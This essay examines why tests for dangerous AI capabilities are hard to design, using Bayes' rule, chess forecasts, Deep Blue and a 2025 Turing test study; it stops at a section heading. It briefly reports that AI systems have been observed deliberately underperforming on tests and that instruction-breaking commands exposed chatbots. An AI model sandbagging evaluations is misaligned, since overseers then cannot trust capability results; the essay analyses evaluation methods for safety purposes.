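# Why tests for dangerous AI capabilities are hard to design: lessons from forecasts about general intelligence

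## From a test result to a claim about intelligence or danger

AI companies, government institutes and outside groups test new AI systems for the ability to help people do serious harm, such as guiding someone with no training through making a biological weapon. Since September 2023, a growing number of companies have published policies that promise stricter safeguards, and in some cases a halt, once a system reaches a certain level of ability in these tests. For these policies to work, the tests must measure what the testers want to know.

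Since the 1950s, researchers have named single achievements that they expected would show general intelligence in a machine or lead to it. Champion-level chess was one of the earliest. Machines later reached several of these achievements without having general intelligence. Like those forecasts, tests for dangerous capabilities use what a system visibly does to support a claim about a property that nobody can observe directly.

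### Hidden properties and their stand-ins

*General intelligence* is the ability to learn and do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do, from bookkeeping to speaking Portuguese. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition, arguing that human cognition is not really general either and that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. That requirement is severe, and psychology has long worked without it by using constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains these as theoretical quantities that researchers infer from indicators because, unlike height, they cannot be measured directly.

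A *milestone forecast* is a prediction that a specific achievement will show, require or lead to general intelligence, or make AI dangerous. An example is "A machine that beats the world chess champion will be able to think about anything."

A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI system can do, for instance by counting how many of a hundred faulty computer programs it repairs. It doesn't measure what the system tends to do or what its owner allows it to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system's success at a task is, by itself, little evidence of when the system will attempt that task or how reliably it will succeed.

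A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, stated in advance by a developer or regulator, at which stronger safeguards are required. A typical threshold is the ability to give a beginner significant help with a known biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine of them.

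Nobody can ethically check whether an amateur with an AI system could build the weapon. Evaluators can instead check whether the system helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on the subject, an example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The exam is a *proxy*, something measurable that evaluators test in place of what they want to know. The written part of a driving test is a more familiar proxy.

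How good a proxy is depends on its *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures what its designers claim it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, even counting those that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These were academic benchmarks from 2018 to 2024, so the figures are only an indirect guide to the tests that companies run for dangerous capabilities.

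*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other means they already have. If 20 beginners in 100 finish an exercise with search engines and textbooks, and 30 in 100 finish it when they also have an AI system, the uplift is 10 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Uplift also depends on the baseline. The OpenAI policy that METR reviewed measured help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021, so a system could meet the policy's threshold without being any more useful than the previous year's chatbots.

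*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to get the best performance a system is capable of. For example, testers might give a system a calculator and ten attempts at a problem instead of one unaided attempt. Elicitation can greatly affect a test result. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a METR finding that, on certain tasks in which a system takes many steps on its own, differences in elicitation changed measured ability much more than differences between model versions did.

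### If-then commitments

The usual way to attach a decision to a test is an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, says that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until they are ready. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose policies he describes.) His worked example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, some time and money, and no deep expertise. The developer of such a model may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely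 to steal it.

Part of the attraction of such commitments is political, because people who expect the capability next year and people who expect it never can sign the same one. The second group thinks it will require little beyond the testing. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) also called on the major companies to lay out such commitments to cover the period until regulation is complete. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes how companies apply two thresholds in sequence. One marks an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, and the other marks whether the system is acceptable with the safeguards in place.

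It is hard to define the threshold at which an AI capability counts as dangerous. If a company words the threshold loosely, nobody can tell whether a system has reached it. But the more concrete the wording, such as a score on a named benchmark, the less closely the threshold tracks the danger. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raised this second problem about "red lines" for AI systems that do AI research.

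Some policies leave a buffer by requiring safeguards once tests suggest that a system is getting close to a dangerous ability. That works only if weaker versions of the ability show up well before the dangerous one. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that anyone can count on this, because the warning signs might appear late or together with the danger.

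### What a passed test is worth

Milestone forecasts and threshold tests both infer a hidden property, G, from success at a task, T. In a milestone forecast, T might be winning at chess and G general intelligence. In a threshold test, T might be answering difficult laboratory questions and G the ability to help a beginner complete the real work. The threshold test has the advantage of a narrow G. An experiment could in principle show whether a machine has that ability, whereas people could watch the same machine for a year and still disagree about whether it had general intelligence. But the decisive experiment would mean making and releasing the weapon, as Karnofsky notes of his own idealized version, so in practice this G stays hidden too.

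How far T should raise one's confidence in G follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(G \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(T \mid G)\,P(G) + P(T \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

Here P(G) is the prior, the probability of G before the test. P(T | G) is the rate at which systems with G pass, and P(T | not G) is the rate at which systems without G pass.

Suppose the prior probability that a system has G is 10%, and systems with G pass the test 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 have G, and 90 of those pass. If the 900 systems without G pass only 1% of the time, 9 of them pass, so 90 of the 99 passing systems have G, or about 91%. If they pass half the time, 450 of them pass, so only 90 of the 540 passing systems have G, or about 17%.

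| Share of systems without G that pass | Probability of G after a pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

The tester learns nothing from the pass in the last row, because systems with and without G pass equally often. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes the general point that the strength of a result as evidence depends on the ratio of those two rates. That ratio is 90 in the top row and 1.8 in the 50% row.

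The prior also matters. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written essays that wrongly flags 5% of human work. A positive result is right about 16% of the time when 1 essay in 100 comes from an AI system, and 95% of the time when half of them do. But people at least know they are guessing at the prior, and they argue about it openly. The rate at which systems without G pass is easier to overlook, and nobody knows it before such systems exist.

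Experience from before machines can pass a test is a misleading guide to what passing shows. Before any machine played chess well, every good player was a person with general intelligence, whether or not chess required it, so the false-pass rate appeared to be zero. Then engineers, drawn to chess because it was famous, built a system for that task alone. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can achieve with enough training data without producing any general reasoning ability. Karnofsky raises a smaller version of this worry about threshold tests, which a system may pass because its training data contained similar problems.

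Adding more tests helps less than one might expect, because the tests can share a flaw. If ten benchmarks all reward the same shortcut, a system that uses it passes all ten, and the ten results provide little more evidence than one would.

### What a failed test is worth

A failed test shows that one attempt, with one set of prompts and tools, did not succeed. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put this in terms of bounds: a pass sets a lower bound on what a system can do, and a failure sets no upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the best out of the system. (The lower bound is on T. Whether it reaches as far as G is the question of the previous section, and they say themselves that it rests on the proxy being a good one.)

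How much a failed test lowers the chance that a system has G depends on elicitation. Among the same 1,000 systems, 10 with G and 891 without it fail the better of the two tests, so a system that fails has a 1.1% chance of having G. If the testers elicit badly and only 30 of the 100 systems with G pass, that chance is about 7%, not far below the initial 10%.

A very easy test is informative mainly when a system fails it. Suppose that 99% of systems with G pass, and half of those without G do too. A failure lowers the probability of G to about 0.2%, while a pass raises it only to 18%. This is roughly the reasoning behind quizzes on biology and chemistry: a system that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. Karnofsky (2024) observes in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that such tests reassure only while systems do badly on them. Once systems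 do well, the results neither reassure nor clearly signal danger.

Rare behavior is even harder to test for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a system that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 attempts with one that does so once in 2,000. After 520 attempts with no harmful output, the odds that the system being tested is the worse one fall by only 23%.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a capability, and Karnofsky thinks that complete certainty will probably never be possible. Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse, where testers need only be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Against amateurs they probably can be, especially if they work with a version of the model that has had no safety training. The exception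 weakens against a well-funded state or if someone steals the model, and it fails if a system deliberately underperforms on tests, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says researchers have observed in experiments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly says that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden capability exists.

### What each error costs

A tester can wrongly conclude that a system has an ability (a false alarm) or that it lacks one (a miss). In forecasts about general intelligence, both errors mostly waste money and damage reputations. When the ability concerns a weapon that could kill very many people, a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Bengio and colleagues write that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation", and they want large safety margins wherever a decision depends on a system lacking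 some ability.

Karnofsky's December paper gives a rule for weighing misses against false alarms. Safeguards should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. In an invented example, a catastrophe costs $100 billion, a system with G and no extra safeguards has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to one, and safeguards that remove the risk cost $1 billion. A miss costs $10 billion on average and a false alarm $1 billion, so the safeguards are worthwhile if the probability of G is above 10%. A developer should therefore add them when the weak test puts that probability at 17%, even though the system most likely lacks G, but 17% is too low to justify announcing that general intelligence has arrived. If the catastrophe cost ten times as much, the threshold for safeguards would fall to 1%, and even a system that had failed the better test would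 need them, because its probability of having G would still be 1.1%.

False alarms also have drawbacks, though. One researcher interviewed about red lines warned that drawing them too early could hold back beneficial work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may be ineffective or harmful while waiting leaves society exposed. A better test eases this dilemma. With the original invented figures, a developer who put safeguards on every system that passed the weak test would spend $540 billion across the 1,000 systems to avert $900 billion of expected damage. The better test would avert the same damage for $99 billion.

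## Chess and the founders' forecasts

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He had written the address with Allen Newell. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, also forecast that within the same ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". They added that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does, but they didn't say how far off that was.

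The founders had few working programs on which to base their forecasts. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from Simon's address, which describes one program that played a fair game of checkers and several others that played chess at a rudimentary level. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

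### When, how and what next

The chess forecast in the address was only about a date. Newell and Simon went further in a 1958 paper on chess programs, written with J. C. Shaw, which said that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. Many of their contemporaries agreed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck on the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s. They believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behavior, and that they could isolate them in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work.

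Douglas Hofstadter predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone, because any program that good would be a program "of general intelligence". It might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Hofstadter labelled this a speculation and gave no date. Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the speculation seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

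| Claim | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be champion by 1967 | Simon and Newell | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| An unbeatable chess program must have general intelligence | Hofstadter | The winning program did not have it |
| Great chess will reveal principles that carry over to other intellectual work | Newell, Shaw and Simon, and many early researchers | The winning method relied heavily on features of chess |

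Even if the same kind of machine had won in 1967, as forecast, the founders' other two claims would still have been wrong, though people often remember the date as their mistake. A test is useless if a machine can reach the milestone without having the property that the milestone was supposed to reveal, whereas a late milestone is only an inconvenience for test designers.

### The hidden premise

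The reasoning from chess to general intelligence goes roughly like this:

1. People play great chess by using their general intelligence.
2. A machine can play great chess only in the way that people do.
3. So a machine that plays better than every person has general intelligence.

The first premise is questionable. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that somebody could have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and how many brilliant people play mediocre chess. Still, great players do draw on memory, planning and judgment that are useful for other things too, so we can grant the premise.

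The second premise matters more, but people rarely stated it. In terms of Bayes' rule, the premise is that systems without general intelligence pass the test at a rate of about zero.

People had decent reasons to believe this in 1957. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a game in which each side makes 40 moves could unfold in roughly 35 to the power of 80 ways, a number with more than 120 digits. No computer could ever work through all of them, so it seemed that a machine would have to pick out the few moves worth considering, as a strong player does.

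Simon and Newell distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, where managers rely on judgment. For ill-structured problems they proposed heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but don't guarantee a solution. They thought a theory of heuristic problem solving would explain how people solve problems and let computers simulate the process. On that view, a program that improved at chess would also be getting closer to human thought.

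### How Deep Blue chose its moves

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Moshe Vardi later recalled, as editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, that he flew to New York for the first game, which Kasparov won, and found Kasparov's confidence so convincing that he went home and missed the second. Deep Blue didn't take the title, because it was an exhibition match, but it had essentially done what Simon and Newell forecast, about 30 years later than they expected.

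Deep Blue chose each move by looking a limited number of moves ahead, scoring the positions it reached there, and working backward from the scores to the best move. It did this without imitating a grandmaster. The scores came from a formula that added up such things as the pieces left on each side and the safety of the kings.

Suppose White can play move A or B, and Black has two replies to each. After A, the replies lead to positions that score +3 and −1 for White. After B, they lead to +1 and 0. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth −1 and B is worth 0. White should therefore play B, even though the highest-scoring position follows A. A chess program applies the same rule at every level of a much larger tree of moves.

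The program can also skip much of the tree. If it has already found that B is worth 0, and the first reply it examines after A scores −1, it can stop looking at A, because Black can choose that reply whatever the other one scores. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits Newell and Simon with inventing it, independently of John McCarthy and two others, so the forecasters contributed part of the method that eventually won.

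The rest was largely speed. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, gives Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's as 2. In three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions. At 35 legal moves per position, that is enough to check every possibility almost 7 single moves ahead, or about 13 with ideal pruning, though the real program searched some lines of play more deeply than others. The magazine column *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* traces this speed to 1985, when Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a doctoral student, built a custom chip for the slowest part of an earlier program. That program, Chiptest, examined 50,000 positions a second, and Deep Blue was 4,000 times faster.

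So the second premise was false, because a machine could play great chess in a way that no person could. Davis, writing after an earlier match that Kasparov won, observed that Deep Blue couldn't talk about poetry or answer a question as simple as "What is checkmate?" He also thought it knew astonishingly little about chess. That is a slight overstatement, since its engineers had put a good deal of their own chess knowledge into the scoring formula, but the program could use that knowledge only to choose a move.

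Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. In Davis's view, Kasparov won the earlier match because he could step outside the game, find the machine's weaknesses and exploit them. Davis added that this ability would remain important even if a later machine overcame it at chess, which happened soon afterward. I think this is a fair defense of abstraction, but it gives up on chess as a test for it. If a system without the ability can beat the best player who has it, the result of a match no longer shows which of them has it.

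McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was unimpressed by the victory. According to Vardi, McCarthy complained that the fixation on winning tournaments had "come at scientific cost", and he was disappointed that Deep Blue owed its success to computing power rather than a deep understanding of the game. In a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, McCarthy also pointed out that chess programs rely on the limited number of moves available in each position. In the board game Go, a typical position offers about 250 moves, so 36 billion positions would cover every possibility only four or five single moves ahead.

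### Moravec's paradox

The founders chose chess partly because people find it hard, but human difficulty turned out to be a poor guide to what is hard for a machine. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. It holds that high-level reasoning needs very little computation, while perception and movement need an enormous amount. Informally, what is easy for a person is hard for a computer, and vice versa.

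Deep Blue could beat Kasparov, but an engineer had to sit at the board and move the pieces. The usual explanation for why chess was easier to automate than seeing and moving is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and people do both without noticing the work involved, whereas chess and algebra are recent and feel like work.

In the 1950s, people had little reason to suspect this. Armstrong and colleagues note that computers were already doing mathematical work that only very skilled people could do, so it was natural to assume understanding ordinary English would be no harder. Shakey, a robot built at Stanford in the late 1960s, was an early lesson. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine claimed that, with the right equipment, such a robot could explore the moon for months without instructions. According to a later history that Muehlhauser quotes,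 Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

The mathematician I. J. Good chose a more sensible milestone than chess. In 1962 he suggested that the hard part was probably to get a machine as far as the potential intelligence of a lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". He thought that getting from there to a human baby, and even to a baby Newton, would be mostly a matter of expense. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, so the better milestone did not make his date accurate.

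### Did the definition move?

A standard reply is that chess did require intelligence, as everyone agreed before 1997, and that people changed the definition once a machine could play it. Researchers call this the AI effect. According to Vardi, McCarthy also complained about it, saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

The complaint is fair against some critics. In 2011 the IBM program Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the philosopher John Searle objected that Watson didn't know it had won. No quiz score could meet that objection. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese room, sets no limit on what machines can do. He held that a program could match all of a person's behavior and still understand nothing. Someone who thinks this should never have accepted a chess match, or any other performance, as a test.

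But the reply works less well for general intelligence, because people wrote down what they meant by it long before Deep Blue. In 1957, Simon and Newell spoke of the whole range of problems to which the human mind has been applied. Hofstadter imagined a program that could talk about poetry. Deep Blue met neither standard, so denying in 1997 that it had general intelligence didn't require a new one.

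Newell and Simon (1976) offered an older standard for intelligence in the narrower sense in their Turing Award lecture. They said that for a system with limited processing resources, intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". A system shows it by trying promising solutions before poor ones. Deep Blue meets this standard to some extent, since pruning lets it skip moves that cannot matter. But Kasparov nearly matched it while examining one position for every 100 million of Deep Blue's, which suggests that he was far better at choosing which ones to examine.

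Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, drew a related distinction between the tasks that programs had mastered, such as playing games and diagnosing diseases, and the functions that an intelligent system needs, such as recognizing things and acquiring knowledge. A history of AI could be organized around either. He called the two "almost orthogonal", meaning that they vary nearly independently. If he was right, a program's mastery of a new task is weak evidence of progress on the functions.

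I think playing chess did show some intelligence, and that critics are too quick to call Deep Blue a mere calculator. The inference from chess to general intelligence still failed by the standards the forecasters themselves had set.

### How bad was the wider record?

Chess may have been an unlucky choice, so the founders' other predictions matter too. Muehlhauser reviewed them for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to discount present forecasts. He tracked down many of the original texts and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973.

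Some of the forecasts were as bold as people remember. In 1959 Good thought it more likely than not that a "really useful artificial brain" would be built within a century. If it was, he guessed it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years, for a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

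In a famous forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". (Vardi dates the line to 1965.) Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. I'm not convinced that this softens the forecast much. Comparative advantage depends on who can do a job at the lowest relative cost, so people could keep one even if machines were able to do everything. Simon made this distinction himself, treating "any work" as a claim about what is technically possible and the jobs left to people as a matter of economics.

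The other quotation is much weaker evidence. The *Life* article on the robot Shakey quotes Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said the journalist described demonstrations he had never seen. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". I would leave the quotation out of any count of failed forecasts.

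Not everyone shared the boldest forecasts. The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Roughly three in four thought computers would take more than 20 years to show intelligence at the adult human level: 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The respondents don't seem to have been asked how confident they were.

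Armstrong and colleagues studied a longer period, using 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012 and collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 years for non-experts'. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

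These figures are a reason to distrust dates stated with confidence, but they come from a lopsided sample. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 individual forecasts that grew out of the institute's search. About 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people who answered one blogger's interview questions in 2011 and 2012. A search by people with other contacts might have found a different pattern.

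To explain why experts do no better than anyone else at predicting general intelligence, Armstrong and colleagues draw on research into expert judgment, which finds that experts do well when they get quick feedback and face the same kind of task repeatedly. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, while someone who predicts general intelligence may wait a whole career to find out.

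The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field, shows how reasonable people can go wrong in this situation. It suggested that ten researchers could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues find the full document careful. Its organizers, who included McCarthy, Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, broke the problem into parts and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. They had a good record of turning messy problems into workable models, and these problems looked similar. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time.

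Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", where enough effort and money will achieve the goal, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable. Champion-level chess turned out to need a lot of grind, as the 4,000-fold increase in speed suggests, and by the 1990s it was not hard to see coming. That success is little help in predicting when a goal that depends on new ideas will be reached.

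### The sceptics and the same premise

Some people resisted the optimism. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers. Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" At the same event, Shannon thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer.

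Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the hype if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, especially if he had talked mostly to the optimists. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that this is hard to know with 50 years of hindsight.

The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he described a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and predicted that the optimism of the 1960s would follow it. He said decent chess computers were still a long way off and that computers would struggle with the ambiguity of human language. Armstrong and colleagues call this astoundingly prescient for an outsider, and Muehlhauser agrees that Dreyfus was largely right for roughly the right reasons.

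Dreyfus then went too far, suggesting that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near" and that in the long run researchers would have to think about non-digital machines. Digital computers went on to beat every human player at chess. Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, arguing that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with the methods of his day. Armstrong and colleagues read Dreyfus as claiming a real limit on progress. I think theirs is the better reading, given his remark about non-digital machines.

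Dreyfus and the optimists he attacked relied on much the same premise, that a machine would have to think as people do to become chess champion. The optimists concluded that a champion machine would be intelligent, while Dreyfus saw that computers worked quite differently from people and concluded that they would stay well short of the best players. Neither side gave enough weight to the possibility that a machine could play as well as a human champion by a different method.

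Dreyfus's version of the mistake is more worrying for tests of dangerous capabilities. A system might give someone useful help with building a weapon despite having gaps that no human expert has, just as Deep Blue played championship chess without being able to say what checkmate is. Evaluators may miss this danger if they assume that a system cannot help because it fails at things any human adviser would find easy.

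## The Turing test and ARC-AGI

Deep Blue won at chess because engineers could build a machine for that one fixed task. An obvious way to prevent this is to test systems on tasks that nobody knows beforehand. Alan Turing proposed such a test in 1950, and François Chollet published another, ARC-AGI, in 2019. AI systems have since done very well on both, but the people who ran the tests don't claim that those systems have general intelligence.

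### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" but soon put it aside as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version researchers now use, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and has to identify the person.

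Typing hides the witness's body and voice, and the interrogator can bring up almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, finds a checkmate, and spends 30 seconds adding 34957 to 70764 before giving an answer that is wrong by 100. A person could easily make that mistake, so a machine built to win the game might do well to make one too.

Turing knew that the imitation game could be unfair to machines, which might think very differently from people. But he wrote that this objection need not trouble us if a machine played the game well anyway. In terms of Bayes' rule, he accepted that some capable machines would fail and didn't worry much about incapable ones passing.

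Turing's forecast was modest. He believed that in about fifty years, computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He didn't say that winning the game would prove general intelligence. His friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper as more propaganda than philosophy, meant to persuade people that computers could behave intelligently, and recalled Turing giggling over some passages as he read them aloud.

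### AI-complete problems

By the late 1980s, researchers called a problem AI-complete if it seemed that only a machine with general intelligence could solve it, so that solving one such problem would amount to solving all of them. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems in computer science, such as deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list within a given mileage. Any problem in a large class can be translated into the salesman problem, so a fast method for solving that problem would give a fast method for the whole class.

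Mathematicians have proved this about the traveling salesman problem, but nobody has proved anything like it about understanding language or recognizing objects, the usual examples of AI-complete problems. The argument that language is AI-complete used sentences like "Anna thanked Maria because she had lent her the car." Grammar doesn't settle who lent the car, but readers know it was Maria because people thank those who lend them things. The meaning of a sentence can depend on any fact about the world, so it seemed that a machine could understand language only if it knew a great deal and could reason about all of it.

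Machine translation was also once labeled a task that requires general intelligence, and large language models now translate well. This could mean that translation never required general intelligence, that language models have it, or that they still fail on the cases that matter. We can't tell which from the label, because nobody had said how good the translations would have to be.

The Turing test seems to be the best candidate for an AI-complete problem, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has proposed it as the defining one. The interrogator can pose any problem that fits into a text message, but the test covers only the problems the interrogator does pose.

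### The 2025 experiment

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds and was the interrogator in four of them. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then picked the one who seemed human and gave a reason. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. Games had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

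Jones and Bergen tested three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. A basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included some recent news. A longer "persona" prompt also told the model to act like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a period. They chose this persona because it had done best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

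The table shows how often interrogators picked each system as the human. Pure guessing would give 50%.

| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

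When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. They weren't simply guessing, since they picked the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time. Jones and Bergen conclude that this is the first robust evidence of any system passing the original three-party test.

Turing's forecast set a lower bar than this, and GPT-4.5 and Llama cleared it even with the basic prompt, about 25 years later than he predicted. ELIZA came within three percentage points of it among the Prolific participants, though over only 73 games. Many of those who judged ELIZA to be the human said it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI system. So a script from the 1960s can nearly reach Turing's bar because people in 2025 expect chatbots to talk a certain way.

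GPT-4o and ELIZA did about equally badly in the game. If it measured intelligence, GPT-4o should have beaten ELIZA easily, because GPT-4o can write programs and explain a legal contract, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's words back into questions. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when the researchers gave it a persona that included not having wide knowledge of the world, even though the new prompt did not make the model any more intelligent.

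The interrogators' choice of questions explains much of this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most successful interrogators made bizarre remarks to see what would happen, or tried commands that sometimes make a chatbot break its instructions, but few people thought of doing either. Although the test can in principle cover every field of human endeavor, these games covered only what two strangers chose to chat about for four minutes.

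Jones and Bergen write that the Turing test is fundamentally a test "of humanlikeness", that no single test of intelligence could be decisive, and that this one should count alongside other evidence. They don't claim that GPT-4.5 has general intelligence, but they do claim that a current system can stand in for a person in a short conversation without the other party noticing, which matters for fraud and for jobs that consist of such conversations.

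They also argue that the models can't have won by simple tricks alone, because each had to seem more human than a particular real person. This is only partly convincing. Typing style was the most common kind of reason interrogators gave, and a model with a well-chosen style can beat a real person who writes in full sentences if the interrogator judges by style. The researchers suggest longer games, expert interrogators and payment for correct answers, which would make a pass more meaningful but would also make the result depend even more on who the interrogator is.

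### Intelligence as efficient learning

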